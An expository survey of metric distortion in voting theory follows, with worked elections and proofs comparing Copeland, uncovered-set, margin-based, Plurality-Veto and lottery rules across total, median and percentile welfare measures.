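### An election with a loss of 4.92

With W at −2, X at 0 and Y at 2, and the voters split evenly between 0 and 1, the social cost of W is exactly five times that of X. In that election, however, W reaches X only through two ties. One more voter, off the line and at distance 2 from all three candidates, turns both ties into wins:

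| Voters | Position | Distance to W | Distance to X | Distance to Y | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | X, W, Y |
| 100 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | Y, X, W |
| 1 | off the line | 2 | 2 | 2 | W, Y, X |
| Social cost | | 502 | 102 | 302 | |

W beats Y by 101 votes to 100, Y beats X by 101 to 100, and X beats W by 200 to 1. If W wins, the social cost is 502/102, or about 4.92, times the lowest possible. With two groups of k voters and one other voter, the ratio is (5k + 2)/(k + 2). This is 4.33 for groups of ten and 4.99 for groups of a thousand, and it approaches five as the groups grow.

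The last voter cannot be on the line, because anyone there who is at least as close to W as to Y is at 0 or to its left, and is therefore closer to X than to Y. We can instead place the voter in a plane where the distance between two points is the larger of their horizontal and vertical separations. The point two units above X is then at distance 2 from all three candidates.

The example still works without voters who are equally far from two candidates. If W moves to −1.98 and Y to 1.99, and the last voter is at distances 2, 2.01 and 2.02 from W, Y and X, then every voter strictly prefers the candidates in the order shown, and the ratio is still 4.88.

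### The same loss without a tie for first place

In a three-way cycle, the Copeland and Slater rules both produce a three-way tie, so the loss could be due to how the tie is broken. Replacing Y with three candidates, Y1, Y2 and Y3, all at the same point, removes the tie. Each voter is equally far from all three, so the distances fit any order among them. Every voter ranks the three together in Y's old place, with 67 voters using the order Y1, Y2, Y3, 67 using Y2, Y3, Y1, and 67 using Y3, Y1, Y2. The three then form a cycle of their own, with each win by 134 votes to 67.

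| Candidate | Beats | Wins |
|---|---|---|
| W | Y1, Y2, Y3 | 3 |
| Y1 | Y2, X | 2 |
| Y2 | Y3, X | 2 |
| Y3 | Y1, X | 2 |
| X | W | 1 |

W is the only Copeland winner. It is also the only Slater winner, because the ranking W, Y1, Y2, Y3, X reverses two results, Y3's win over Y1 and X's win over W, while any ranking with X on top reverses at least four and any ranking with Y1, Y2 or Y3 on top reverses at least three. Both rules therefore elect W, although 200 of the 201 voters prefer X. The social costs of W and X are still 502 and 102.

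### Any majority-only rule faces the same problem

Suppose a rule receives only the information that a beats b, b beats c and c beats a. It has to elect one of the three. Whichever it elects, some electorate produces exactly this cycle and puts the winner in W's position:

| If the rule elects | Voters ranking a, b, c | Voters ranking b, c, a | Voters ranking c, a, b |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 100 | 100 |
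| b | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| c | 100 | 100 | 1 |

In each row, the winner is the first choice of a single voter. All three rows have the same majority relation, so the rule elects the same candidate in each, and in one row the loss is 4.92. Larger groups bring the loss as close to five as we like.

The argument also works for a rule that does not treat the candidates equally. If the rule prefers whoever comes first in the alphabet, for example, the argument uses the row for that candidate. Counting first places would reveal the problem, but a rule that does so uses more than majority results.

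Anshelevich and colleagues proved that the Copeland rule has a distortion of exactly five. Goel and colleagues point out that the proof uses a three-way cycle, so the lower bound of five holds for every majority-only rule that does not use chance.

### Why the groups must be unequal

The argument needs the groups to differ in size, which the majority relation hides. Goel and colleagues give an example with one voter for each of the three rankings. Two of the voters are in the positions of the large groups above, and the third is at distance 1 from every candidate. The three voters are at distances 2, 3 and 1 from W and 0, 1 and 1 from X, which gives a ratio of 6/2 = 3. No distances that fit these ballots give a higher ratio. If we enlarge the first two groups to 100 voters each and keep the single third voter, the majority relation stays the same but the ratio rises to 501/101, or 4.96.

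Munagala and Wang prove more generally that if the vote shares in the pairwise contests are the same all the way around a cycle of candidates, every candidate has a distortion of at most three. The lower bound of five therefore needs unequal margins, which a majority-only rule cannot use.

Equal groups do give a bound of five when the measure of welfare is the median voter's cost. For this result, Anshelevich and colleagues use three equal groups that rank W, Y, X; Y, X, W; and X, W, Y. The following distances, for example, fit these rankings:

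| Ranking | Distance to W | Distance to X | Distance to Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| W, Y, X | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Y, X, W | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| X, W, Y | 3 | 1 | 3 |

The median cost is 5 for W and 1 for X. In this example, the three candidates are symmetric even in the complete ballots, so the bound of 5 on median cost applies to every deterministic rule. The bound on total cost applies only to rules that see only majority results.

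### Five is unavoidable whenever every candidate loses to someone

One might hope that three-way cycles are an exception and that larger tournaments allow a better choice. Frank and Lederer rule this out with a construction that works for any majority relation. They pick a candidate X and place every other candidate according to the number of steps in its shortest weak majority path to X. Two equally large groups of voters are at 0 and 1, as before:

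| Steps to X | Position | Distance from voters at 0 | Distance from voters at 1 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (X itself) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | −2 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | −4 | 4 | 5 | 9 |

The two groups' votes can cancel out between any two candidates whose numbers of steps are equal or differ by one. A fixed number of extra voters, two for each such win, then decide these contests as the majority relation requires. These voters are off the line and equally far from all the candidates.

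If two candidates' path lengths differ by two or more, both groups rank the candidate with the shorter path higher. This agrees with the majority relation, because a candidate that beat or tied someone two or more steps closer to X would have a shorter path. The ballots therefore reproduce the original majority relation. As the two large groups grow, the extra voters matter less, and the social cost of a candidate k steps away approaches 1 + 2k times that of X.

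The upper bound for a path of k steps is also 1 + 2k, so the majority relation alone determines the best possible guarantee for each winner. If there are no ties, there are three cases:

- A Condorcet winner reaches everyone in one step, and its guarantee is three.
- Any other uncovered candidate loses to someone, so it needs two steps to reach at least one rival. Its guarantee is five.
- A covered candidate needs at least three steps to reach some rival, so its guarantee is seven or worse.

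In a tournament without a Condorcet winner, the uncovered candidates are therefore exactly the ones with the best possible guarantee. This is a reason, independent of Moulin's axioms, to choose from the uncovered set.

### No deterministic rule can guarantee less than three

More information can improve the guarantee, but not to less than three. When voters split evenly between two candidates, half of them may be at the loser's position and the other half midway between the two, which makes the winner's social cost three times the loser's. Moving the second half slightly towards the winner makes every preference strict while keeping the ratio as close to three as we like.

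The resulting lower bound of three, due to Anshelevich and colleagues, applies to every deterministic rule, because with only two candidates, complete rankings give no more information than the vote between them. Kempe notes that the example needs only one dimension.

An exact tie is not necessary either. With an odd number of voters n, a candidate that wins by a single vote has a worst-case ratio of 3 − 4/(n + 1), which is 2.98 for 201 voters.

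Anshelevich and colleagues left open whether any rule could guarantee three in all elections. *Resolving the Optimal Metric Distortion Conjecture* (Gkatzelis, Halpern and Shah, 2020) gives a rule that does, so three is the exact limit for deterministic rules that use complete rankings. The rule's winner has the same welfare guarantee as a Condorcet winner, even in elections without one.

Frank and Lederer describe a simpler rule with the same guarantee, the Plurality-Veto rule of Fatih Erdem Kizilkaya and David Kempe. Each candidate starts with one point for every voter who ranks it first. The voters then take turns, and each removes a point from the candidate they rank lowest among those with points left. The last candidate to lose a point wins.

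In the election with 201 voters, X and Y start with 100 points each and W with one. Once one of the 100 voters who rank W last has taken a turn, W has no points left, and at least 99 voters have yet to take theirs. W therefore cannot win, whatever the order of the turns. The rule elects X or Y, and Y's social cost is 2.96 times that of X.

### What a lottery adds

The three-way cycle argument relies on choosing the electorate after learning which candidate the rule elects. It is less effective against a rule that picks the winner at random, because the distances that are worst for one winner are better for another.

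A lottery gives each candidate a probability of winning. Its social cost is the average of the candidates' social costs, weighted by their probabilities, and its distortion compares this average with the lowest social cost of any candidate. The distances may depend on the probabilities but not on which candidate is drawn.

Frank and Lederer describe the lottery behind the bipartisan set as a randomised Condorcet winner. A candidate drawn from it is at least as likely to beat a candidate drawn from any other lottery as to lose to them.

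In the three-way cycle, W beats Y, Y beats X and X beats W. The lottery must not lose on average to X, so Y must be at least as likely as W. By the same reasoning, X must be at least as likely as Y, and W at least as likely as X. Each candidate therefore has a probability of one third.

In the election with 201 voters, the lottery has an average social cost of (502 + 102 + 302)/3 = 302, which is 2.96 times that of X, compared with 4.92 times for electing W. The lottery does better because its average path to X is shorter. A candidate with a path of k steps to X has a social cost at most 1 + 2k times that of X. W needs two steps, Y needs one and X needs none, so the average is one step and the lottery's limit is 1 + 2 × 1 = 3.

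### Why the lottery guarantees four

The average path is longer in other tournaments, but Frank and Lederer prove that it never exceeds one and a half steps. For any rival z, every candidate with a positive chance in the lottery can reach z in one step if it beats or ties z, and in two if it loses to z. Since z does not beat the lottery on average, the chance of drawing a candidate that loses to z is at most the chance of drawing one that beats z, and so at most one half. The average path therefore has at most 1 + ½ = 3/2 steps, and the distortion is at most 1 + 2 × 3/2 = 4.

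For the lower bound, Frank and Lederer arrange an odd number m of candidates in a circle, where each beats the next (m − 1)/2 candidates clockwise. Each candidate reaches half of its rivals in one step and the other half in two, so its average distance to all m candidates, counting zero for itself, is 3(m − 1)/(2m). This average is the same for every starting candidate and therefore for every lottery. So for any lottery, there is some candidate X whose average distance from the candidate the lottery picks is at least 3(m − 1)/(2m).

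The construction with voters at 0 and 1 also applies to lotteries, so this path length implies a loss of at least 1 + 3(m − 1)/m = 4 − 3/m. This lower bound is 3 for three candidates, 3.4 for five and 3.97 for 101. Therefore no majority-only rule, even a randomized one, can guarantee a loss below four for every number of candidates.

The randomised Condorcet winner attains the best overall guarantee, but it is not always the best lottery for a particular tournament. In the five-candidate election where W is the only Copeland winner, it gives W and X a probability of one third each and Y1, Y2 and Y3 one ninth each. Its average path to each Y candidate has 4/3 steps, so its distortion can reach 3.67. A lottery that gives W one third and each of the others one sixth has an average path of 7/6 steps to each Y candidate and no more than that to W or X, so its distortion is at most 3.33.

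Ties can make the difference larger. Suppose a beats b, b beats c, and a and c tie. A lottery that divides the probability equally between a and c is a randomised Condorcet winner, although a is unbeaten. Candidate a reaches b in one step, and c reaches b in two by way of a, so the lottery's distortion is exactly four. Electing a without a lottery would guarantee a distortion of at most three. When pairs tie, several lotteries can be randomised Condorcet winners, and some have much lower distortion than others.

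Randomization also helps rules that use more than majority results. *Metric Distortion for Tournament Voting and Beyond* (Charikar, Tan and colleagues, 2025) shows that it strictly improves the best guarantee of margin-based rules. For rules that use complete rankings, it lowers the limit from three to between 2.112 and 2.125, according to bounds collected in *Improved Metric Distortion Bounds for Deterministic Weighted-Tournament Voting Rules* (Lin and Wang, 2026). The exact limit for these randomized rules is still unknown, whereas the limits for majority-only rules, five without randomization and four with it, are exact.

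The guarantee of four applies to the average over possible draws. In the election with 201 voters, the lottery still elects W one time in three, and the cost to voters is then 4.92 times the lowest possible. Good and bad draws may partly balance out for an assembly that makes many decisions this way, but not for a country that elects one president. Munagala and Wang call randomised rules unsatisfying for practical use and interpretation, so much of the research has looked for better deterministic rules. Frank and Lederer's simulated elections suggest that the choice of rule matters less in ordinary cases than these limits imply.

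## What a rule gains by seeing the margins

In the 201-voter election where W's social cost is 4.92 times X's, W beats Y and Y beats X by only 101 votes to 100, while X beats W by 200 to 1. A margin-based rule takes as input the share of voters on each side of every pairwise vote, which is enough information to exclude W.

W can reach X in two ways, both weak. On the direct path, only one voter in 201 prefers W to X, and the one-step bound for that share is 401. On the path through Y, barely half the voters support each step. A rule could require stronger steps, but it cannot require more than half the votes for every step, because if two candidates split the voters evenly, neither would qualify.

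### The weighted uncovered set

Munagala and Wang ask for more than half on one step and accept less than half on the other. Fix a threshold β between ½ and 1. A candidate W belongs to the weighted uncovered set if at least one of the following holds for every rival X:

- W gets at least a share 1 − β of the votes against X.
- Some Y gets at least a share β against X, and W gets at least 1 − β against Y.

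If β is ½, these are weak majority paths of one or two steps. Munagala and Wang choose β = (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618, so the two requirements are 61.8% and 38.2%.

In the election with 201 voters, W gets 0.5% of the vote against X, and Y gets only 50.2% against X, so W does not qualify. X and Y both qualify because each gets at least 49.7% in every contest. Whichever of them wins, the social cost is at most 2.96 times that of X.

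Some candidate always qualifies. Charikar and colleagues prove this in *Metric Distortion for Tournament Voting and Beyond* with a short argument that resembles the one for Copeland winners. A defeat is heavy if the winner gets more than a share β of the votes. Suppose W does not qualify because of some rival X. Then X beats W heavily, and so does every candidate who beats X heavily. W therefore has at least one more heavy defeat than X, so a candidate with the fewest heavy defeats always qualifies.

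The proof also gives a simple rule that elects the candidate with the fewest heavy defeats. In the five-candidate version, where Y1, Y2 and Y3 replace Y, W is the only Copeland winner and X has the fewest pairwise wins. But W loses heavily to X, and each Y candidate loses heavily to another Y candidate, by 134 votes to 67. X's three defeats are all by one vote, so none is heavy and the rule elects X.

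### Where 2 + √5 comes from

Charikar and colleagues, in *Breaking the Metric Voting Distortion Barrier*, give a formula for the distortion at every threshold. Suppose W reaches X through Y, and let w and y again be the distances of W and Y from X, with w at least y. As in the proof for two majority wins, the extra cost of W over X is at most y for voters who prefer W to Y, who are now at least a share 1 − β of the electorate, and at most w for the rest. The average extra cost is therefore at most

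(1 − β)y + βw = y + β(w − y).

In the same proof, preferring Y to X adds y/2 to a voter's minimum distance from X, and preferring W to Y adds (w − y)/2. Twice the average distance to X is therefore at least

βy + (1 − β)(w − y).

Comparing the two lines term by term, the extra cost is at most 1/β times as large in the y term and β/(1 − β) times as large in the other. So

distortion ≤ 1 + 2 × the larger of 1/β and β/(1 − β).

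If w is less than y, the extra cost is below y and the factor 1/β still holds. If W qualifies by its direct vote against X, the one-step bound is 2/(1 − β) − 1 = 1 + 2β/(1 − β).

| Threshold β | 1/β | β/(1 − β) | Bound on distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| 0.55 | 1.82 | 1.22 | 4.64 |
| 0.618 | 1.62 | 1.62 | 4.24 |
| 0.7 | 1.43 | 2.33 | 5.67 |

When β is one half, the bound of five comes from the step into X, and the other term is smaller. Raising β lowers the first term and raises the second until they are equal at β² = 1 − β. This gives a threshold of about 0.618 and a bound of 2 + √5, or about 4.236, which disproved a conjecture by Goel and colleagues that no margin-based rule could do better than five.

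No other threshold does better. For moderate thresholds, Munagala and Wang show this with the familiar line of W at −2, X at 0 and Y at 2. If a share 1 − β of the voters are at 0 and the rest are at 1, W qualifies and its social cost is 1 + 2/β times that of X. For thresholds of 0.618 or more, two candidates are enough to show it.

These examples assume that the rule may elect any qualifying candidate, even a poor one. Suppose 34 voters are at 0, 55 are at 1, and one, who ranks the candidates W, Y, X, is off the line at distance 2 from everyone. W gets 38.9% of the vote against Y, and Y gets 62.2% against X, so W qualifies, although its social cost is 4.12 times that of X and 89 of the 90 voters prefer X to W. Y beats both rivals, so it is the Condorcet winner. The weighted uncovered set can thus contain candidates that the ordinary one excludes. In the election with 21 voters, it contains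 B as well as the Condorcet winner C, while A, with 8 of 21 votes against each rival, falls just short of the threshold. A Condorcet winner always qualifies, so a rule can elect it whenever there is one and keep the guarantee.

### Margins alone do not help

Ranked Pairs and Schulze's rule also use the margins, and both avoid electing W in the example with 201 voters. Anshelevich and colleagues proved that Ranked Pairs has a distortion of at most three when no cycle contains more than four candidates, and conjectured that this bound always holds. Goel and colleagues refuted the conjecture by showing that both rules have a distortion of at least five. Kempe then proved that the distortion of both rules grows in proportion to the square root of the number of candidates, so neither has a constant bound.

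An election with 100 candidates and 12 voters shows how this happens. Let W be candidate 1 and X candidate 100. Two voters rank the candidates in numerical order. Each of the other ten divides that order into blocks of ten consecutive candidates, with shorter blocks at the ends where necessary. They keep the order inside each block but rank the blocks in reverse, so X's block comes first and W's comes last. The ten voters divide the order in different places, so that for each pair of consecutive candidates, exactly one of these voters puts the two in different blocks.

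Each candidate then beats the next by 11 votes to 1, while no candidate beats a lower-numbered one by more than 10 to 2. Ranked Pairs and Schulze's rule both elect W, even though X beats W by 10 votes to 2. Ranked Pairs locks in the 11-to-1 wins first, which ranks the candidates in numerical order. Schulze's rule elects W because a chain of 11-to-1 wins leads from W to every other candidate, while every chain back to W ends in a weaker win.

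Suppose the two voters are at distance 49.5 from every candidate. Each of the other ten is at distance 4.5 from every candidate in their top block, and their distance to any other candidate is 4.5 plus the number of candidates in the blocks they rank above it. These distances fit the ballots and satisfy the triangle inequality. The social cost of X is 144 and that of W is 1,089, 7.56 times as much. With 10,000 candidates in blocks of 100, and 102 voters, the same construction gives a ratio of 67.6.

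The growth stops at the square root because a second bound applies when the one-step bound is weak. Suppose a share ε of the voters prefer W to X. The one-step bound is about 2/ε, so W can be very bad only if ε is small. But both rules elect W over X only if a chain leads from W to X in which at most a share ε of the voters oppose each step. With m candidates, the average voter then opposes at most εm steps, and a flow argument like the one for two-step paths gives a bound proportional to εm. The smaller of the two bounds is largest when ε is about 1/√m.

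The weighted uncovered set avoids the problem by limiting the length of the path. Even with a large majority at every step, a path gives only a weak welfare guarantee if it is long enough for every voter to disagree with at least one step.

### The Unblanketed Set rule

To improve on 4.236, Charikar and colleagues compare W with X in more detail in their paper on tournament voting. Choose a distance t, and call a candidate near if it is at most t from X and far otherwise. Two facts hold for every t:

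- W costs a voter more than t in excess of X only if the voter ranks every near candidate above W.
- A voter who ranks some far candidate above X is more than t/2 from X.

The average extra cost is therefore at most the first group's share of voters, integrated over t. Twice the average distance to X is at least the second group's share, integrated over t. If the first share is at most λ times the second for every t, the social cost of W is at most 1 + 2λ times that of X.

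This test can fail because few voters rank a far candidate above X. In that case we can use a proxy P, a candidate who does well against X. A voter who ranks a far candidate above P must also be at least some distance from X, though this minimum is smaller when P is farther from X. Such a voter counts once t exceeds P's distance from X. At smaller values of t, only the voters who prefer P to X count.

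The Unblanketed Set rule turns this into conditions on vote shares. It elects a candidate W such that every rival X has a suitable proxy P. The proxy is either X itself or a candidate with at least 68.2% of the votes against X. In addition, one of these must hold:

- W gets at least 46.6% against P.
- W gets at least 31.8% against P, and there is a helper Q such that W gets at least 53.4% against Q and Q gets at least 46.6% against P.

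The helper works whether it is near X or far from it:

| Position of Q | Voters who rank every near candidate above W, at most | Voters who rank a far candidate above P or X, at least | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| near | 46.6% (they prefer Q to W) | 31.8% (they prefer W to P) | 1.466 |
| far | 68.2% (they prefer P to W) | 46.6% (they prefer Q to P) | 1.466 |

If W meets the first condition instead, the ratio is at most 53.4/46.6, or 1.15. At small values of t, when P is still far, the first share can be as high as 100% and the second is at least 68.2%, so the ratio is again at most 1.466. The percentages are chosen to make the two larger ratios equal. Their common value λ solves λ³ = λ² + 1, and the distortion is at most 1 + 2λ, or about 3.9312.

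The harder part is to show that some candidate always meets these conditions. Suppose instead that every candidate fails against some rival. Following these failures from one candidate to the next eventually gives a cycle in which each candidate fails against the one before it. For any candidate P in the cycle, let W be the first candidate after P against whom P has less than 68.2%. P is then a permitted proxy for comparing W with its predecessor. W fails that comparison, so P must have more than 53.4% against W.

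So every P leads to a W whom P beats with between 53.4% and 68.2%. Repeating the step from W produces a second cycle made entirely of such wins. For any Q in that cycle, the first candidate after Q who has more than 53.4% against Q can take the role of W, with Q as a valid helper and the candidate just before it as the proxy. That candidate therefore passes a comparison it was supposed to fail, which is a contradiction.

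### Chains of helpers

Lin and Wang extended the rule in 2026 by allowing any number of helpers. For a given number λ, candidate W and proxy P, there is an arrow from a to b if the share of voters who prefer b to W is at most λ times the share who prefer a to P. A path of arrows from W to P replaces the single helper. A path with one arrow corresponds to the direct contest between W and P, and a path with two arrows corresponds to a comparison through one helper Q.

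The length of the path doesn't matter because each distance t requires only one arrow, a property the chains in Ranked Pairs lack. At any t where the comparison is needed, W is far and P is near, so some arrow on the path goes from a far candidate a to a near candidate b. The voters who rank every near candidate above W all prefer b to W. By the definition of the arrow, they are at most λ times as many as the voters who prefer a to P.

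Lin and Wang also relax the condition on the proxy P. Instead of requiring a fixed share of voters to prefer P to X, they require only that the share who prefer X to W be at most λ times the share who prefer P to X. Their Path-Unblanketed Set rule elects a candidate W for which every rival X has such a proxy and a path leading to it.

They prove that a winner always exists when λ is √2, which gives a distortion of at most 1 + 2√2, or about 3.8284. The proof starts as before, with a cycle of failures and a second cycle inside it. The second cycle must contain one of three patterns. The first would make the two sides of a single pairwise vote add up to less than 2/λ², and the second would make them add up to more than λ² − 1. Neither can occur when λ² is 2, because both bounds are then 1 and the two sides always add up to exactly 1. The third is also impossible, because it would make a vote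 share exceed 58% when that share must stay below 50%.

A computer can apply the rule quickly, since it only needs to search one graph for each pair W and P. As with the weighted uncovered set, the bound depends on a bad choice among the qualifying candidates. With only two candidates, the loser qualifies if it has at least 41.4% of the votes, and electing a loser with that share can lead to a social cost 3.83 times the minimum. Electing the Condorcet winner when there is one rules out this example, but nobody has shown that it lowers the bound in general.

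With five or six candidates, the same rule works with a smaller λ, about 1.167, and guarantees 3.3346. Lin and Wang proved this by having a computer rule out every way in which all the candidates could fail. A cycle of six candidates has up to about 6 × 10³⁶ combinations, but linear programming eliminates most of them in large groups. They credit OpenAI's tools, including ChatGPT and Codex, with a primary role in designing this search.

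### What no margin-based rule can achieve

Different sets of ballots can produce the same pairwise shares, and a margin-based rule must elect the same candidate for all of them. Proofs of lower bounds on distortion use this limitation. When the shares are equal all the way around a cycle, every candidate has a distortion of at most three, so an example that proves a lower bound above three needs a cycle with unequal shares.

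Charikar and colleagues found one with five candidates, in which each beats the next by a larger share than the one before, until the last win closes the cycle:

| Contest | Winner's share |
|---|---|
| a beats b | 64.1% |
| b beats c | 67.7% |
| c beats d | 71.6% |
| d beats e | 75.6% |
| e beats a | 60.7% |

Suppose the rule elects b. In some ballots with these shares, 39.3% of the voters rank a first and everyone else ranks e above a. We can place the first group at a's position, the other voters at distance ½ from a, and the other candidates at distance 1 from a. The voters' average distance from a is then half of 0.607, or 0.303. Each voter who prefers a to b is one unit farther from b than from a, so the average distance from b is 0.641 greater, which makes it 3.11 times the average distance from a.

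If the rule elects c, d or e, the same method works with different ballots and the previous candidate as the best one. Each share is 1.056 times the one before, so the ratio stays the same. The method fails if the rule elects a, because e beats a by only 60.7% while d beats e by 75.6%, and these distances would give a ratio of only 2.6. The paper therefore moves c and d to distance ½ from e, which lowers the loss from e without lowering the extra loss from a, and the ratio returns to 3.11. So whichever candidate a margin-based rule elects, the loss can be at least 3.1128 times the minimum. This bound needs at least five candidates, because Ranked Pairs guarantees a ratio of at most three with four or fewer.

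Lin and Wang raised the bound to 3.1828 with 17 candidates. They used linear programming to find 17 electorates, one against each possible winner, that agree on all 136 pairwise shares. They checked these electorates, which use 1,810 ranking entries in total, by computer in exact arithmetic. Adding clones of an existing candidate extends the example to any larger number of candidates. The best possible guarantee for deterministic margin-based rules therefore lies between 3.1828 and 3.8284, and its exact value is unknown.

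### What complete rankings add

The uncovered set also helped show that deterministic rules with complete rankings can guarantee a distortion of three. Munagala and Wang noticed that the candidate in the middle of a two-step path need not be the same for all voters, and they defined the matching uncovered set. A candidate W is in this set if, for every rival X, each voter v can be matched with a voter v′, using everyone exactly once in each role, so that v ranks W at least as high as some candidate C and v′ ranks C at least as high as X. Each matched pair can have its own C.

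Since v is at least as close to W as to C, v is at most d(C, X) farther from W than from X. Since v′ is at least as close to C as to X, d(C, X) is at most 2d(v′, X). Summing over all pairs shows that the social cost of W is at most three times that of X.

Munagala and Wang conjectured that the matching uncovered set always has a member. They could not prove it, but they checked by computer every election with at most 14 voters and candidates combined. Gkatzelis and colleagues proved the conjecture in 2020 by showing the stronger result that C can always be the first choice of v′.

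The Plurality-Veto rule produces such a matching as it runs. Each voter v removes one point from a candidate, and that point came from a voter v′ who ranks the candidate first. This is the candidate v ranks lowest among those with points left, and the eventual winner W still has points then, so v ranks W at least as high as that candidate. Pairing each v with that v′ meets the condition for every rival at once.

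Even with a rule this simple available, there are practical reasons to use only the margins. With 20 candidates there are 190 pairwise shares to publish and check, whereas the number of possible rankings exceeds two billion billion. An organiser can also estimate the shares by asking each voter about a few pairs, as Charikar and colleagues stress in the paper on tournaments. Developers of language models collect human judgements of pairs of outputs in this way.

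Their paper also studies rules based on how voters rank every group of k candidates, for a fixed k. As k grows, the best guarantee for a single winner approaches three. It is enough to know how often each candidate is the favourite and the least favourite in each group.

### How a lottery broke the barrier of three

A lottery over winners does better at every level of information:

| What the rule sees | Best guarantee with a single winner | Best guarantee with a lottery |
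|---|---|---|
| Who wins each pairwise vote | 5 | 4 |
| The share of voters on each side | between 3.1828 and 3.8284 | 3 |
| Complete rankings | 3 | between 2.1126 and 2.1248 |

The margin-based lottery that attains three is called a maximal lottery. It can be defined by a contest in which two parties each choose a candidate, possibly at random, and a randomly drawn voter decides between them. A maximal lottery is a choice that no opposing choice beats more than half the time. For the 201 voters, it elects Y with probability 199/201 and W and X with probability 1/201 each. The average cost is the same as under the majority-only lottery, but W now almost never wins. Germain Kreweras proposed the idea in 1965, and "Breaking the Metric Voting Distortion Barrier" proved the bound of three. Goel and colleagues had already shown that no margin-based lottery can do better.

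For several years nobody could do better than three with complete rankings either. Many rules guarantee three, including electing a randomly chosen voter's favourite. Charikar and colleagues did better in the same paper by combining a maximal lottery with a rule based on the weighted uncovered set. The second rule draws a random voter and elects that voter's favourite within the set. Neither rule beats three alone, but combining them helps because their worst cases differ.

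A maximal lottery comes close to three only if nearly half the voters are clustered around the best candidate X. Suppose clearly more than half of all voters prefer some P to X. Then at least one voter in the cluster prefers P, and since that voter is almost at X, P must be too.

The rule based on the weighted uncovered set does well here. The set contains X or a candidate that covers X, which must then be close to X. A voter v ranks their favourite in the set, W, at least as high as this candidate, so v's distance to X is at least about half the distance w between W and X. Since W is uncovered, at least a share 1 − β of the voters prefer it to X or to some candidate close to X. These voters lose almost nothing if W wins, and the others lose at most w. The average loss over all draws is therefore at most about 2β times the social cost of X, and the ratio is about 1 + 2β. When β is just above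 one half, the ratio is close to two.

The combined rule uses the maximal lottery about 55% of the time. Otherwise, it draws β at random between 0.5 and 0.876 and applies the rule based on the weighted uncovered set. Its distortion is below 2.753.

Later rules have nearly closed the gap between the upper and lower bounds. In 2026 the upper bound fell to 2.5, then 2.1441, then 2.1248, while the lower bound has been 2.1126 since 2022. Lin and Wang report that if a lottery depends only on how voters rank each group of three candidates, the exact limit is 7/3.

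These lotteries can spread the chances over many candidates, including some that most voters dislike. *Beating Metric Distortion 3 by Randomizing over Two Candidates* (Seddighin and Seddighin, 2026) proves that a lottery over two candidates can achieve a distortion below 3 in every election, if the rule may choose their probabilities. The guaranteed improvement is far too small to matter in practice. But if some candidate is the first choice of half the voters, a simple formula gives a lottery over that candidate and one other with a distortion of at most 7/3. No rule that randomises over only two candidates can guarantee a distortion below 7/3 in every election.

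## Other measures of welfare, and where the guarantee disappears

A low total cost can hide very high costs for a few voters, and a few distant voters can dominate a total. We may care more about the typical voter, or about the worst-off ones. In the election with 201 voters, where W is a very bad choice by total cost, the loss looks different under other measures:

| Measure | W | X | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
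| Distance of the median voter | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Distance of the worst-off voter | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Total distance of the 100 worst-off voters | 300 | 101 | 2.97 |
| Total distance of all voters | 502 | 102 | 4.92 |

The uncovered set has a guarantee of five for each of these measures, although other elections are the worst cases for some of them.

### The median voter's cost

A candidate's median cost is the distance to the middle voter when the voters are ordered from nearest to farthest. With an even number of voters, it is the distance to the farther of the middle two.

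Suppose that W reaches X by a weak majority path through Y, and again let w and y be the distances of W and Y from X. At least half the voters prefer Y to X, and each of them is at least y/2 from X, so the median cost of X is at least y/2. At least half the voters also prefer W to Y, and each of them is at least (w − y)/2 from X, so the median cost of X is also at least (w − y)/2. These two lower bounds add up to w/2, so the larger one, and therefore the median cost of X, is at least w/4.

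No voter is more than w farther from W than from X, so the median cost of W exceeds that of X by at most w. Since w is at most four times the median cost of X, the median cost of W is at most five times that of X. If W beats X directly, the median cost of X is at least w/2, so the factor is three.

The proof for total distance added up the distances of all voters, so it had to track how much the two majorities overlap. Here we need only the larger of two bounds, so the overlap doesn't matter.

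The example with three equal groups shows that no deterministic rule can achieve a lower figure for the median, so the Copeland rule is optimal for that measure. For total cost, Anshelevich and colleagues could show only that the rule comes close to optimal.

Some rules that do reasonably well on total cost have no guarantee for the median. In the election with 21 voters, A wins on first places. Suppose its eight supporters are at A, while the other 13 voters share a single point with B, C and D. The total cost of A is only 1.63 times that of C, but the median cost is zero for C and positive for A. Anshelevich and colleagues prove that counting first places and Borda's method both have unbounded median distortion whenever there are more than two candidates.

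The weighted uncovered set, which lowers the guarantee for total cost to 4.236, has the same problem. With only two candidates, one with 40% of the votes is in the set, even though the other 60% of voters may all be at its rival's position. A rule that elects the Condorcet winner whenever there is one avoids this example.

### Better-off and worse-off percentiles

We can generalize the median cost to other percentiles by taking, for any share α, the smallest distance from a candidate within which more than a share α of the voters lie. When α is at least one half, this cost is at least the median cost, so for X it is at least w/4. Replacing X with W still adds at most w, so the factor of five holds for every such α.

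No deterministic rule has any guarantee for percentiles below the median, as Goel and colleagues illustrate with two candidates and an evenly split electorate. The voters who prefer the winner may be at distance 1 from both candidates, while the others are at distance 1 from the winner and almost at the loser's position. Every percentile of voters' distances below the median is then 1 for the winner and almost 0 for the loser.

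Anshelevich and colleagues also give lower limits for the higher percentiles:

| Share α | Guarantee of the uncovered set | No deterministic rule can guarantee less than |
|---|---|---|
| below 1/2 | none | no finite guarantee exists |
| from 1/2 to below 2/3 | 5 | 5 |
| from 2/3 to below 1 | 5 | 3 |

With m candidates, plurality reaches the limit of three once α is at least (m − 1)/m. At least one voter in m ranks the winner W first, and each of these voters is at least w/2 from X, where w is the distance between W and X. The α-percentile of voters' distances to X is therefore at least w/2. The same percentile for W is at most w larger, so it is at most three times the percentile for X. For three candidates, this covers α ≥ 2/3, the same range as the last row of the table.

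If only the worst-off voter matters, electing any voter's favourite is enough to guarantee a factor of three. A voter whose favourite is W is at least w/2 from X, so the greatest distance from any voter to W is at most three times the greatest distance to X. *Randomized Social Choice Functions Under Metric Preferences* (Anshelevich and Postl, 2017) shows that even a lottery cannot improve on three. This standard is so easy to meet that it barely distinguishes between rules.

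### A lottery for the median

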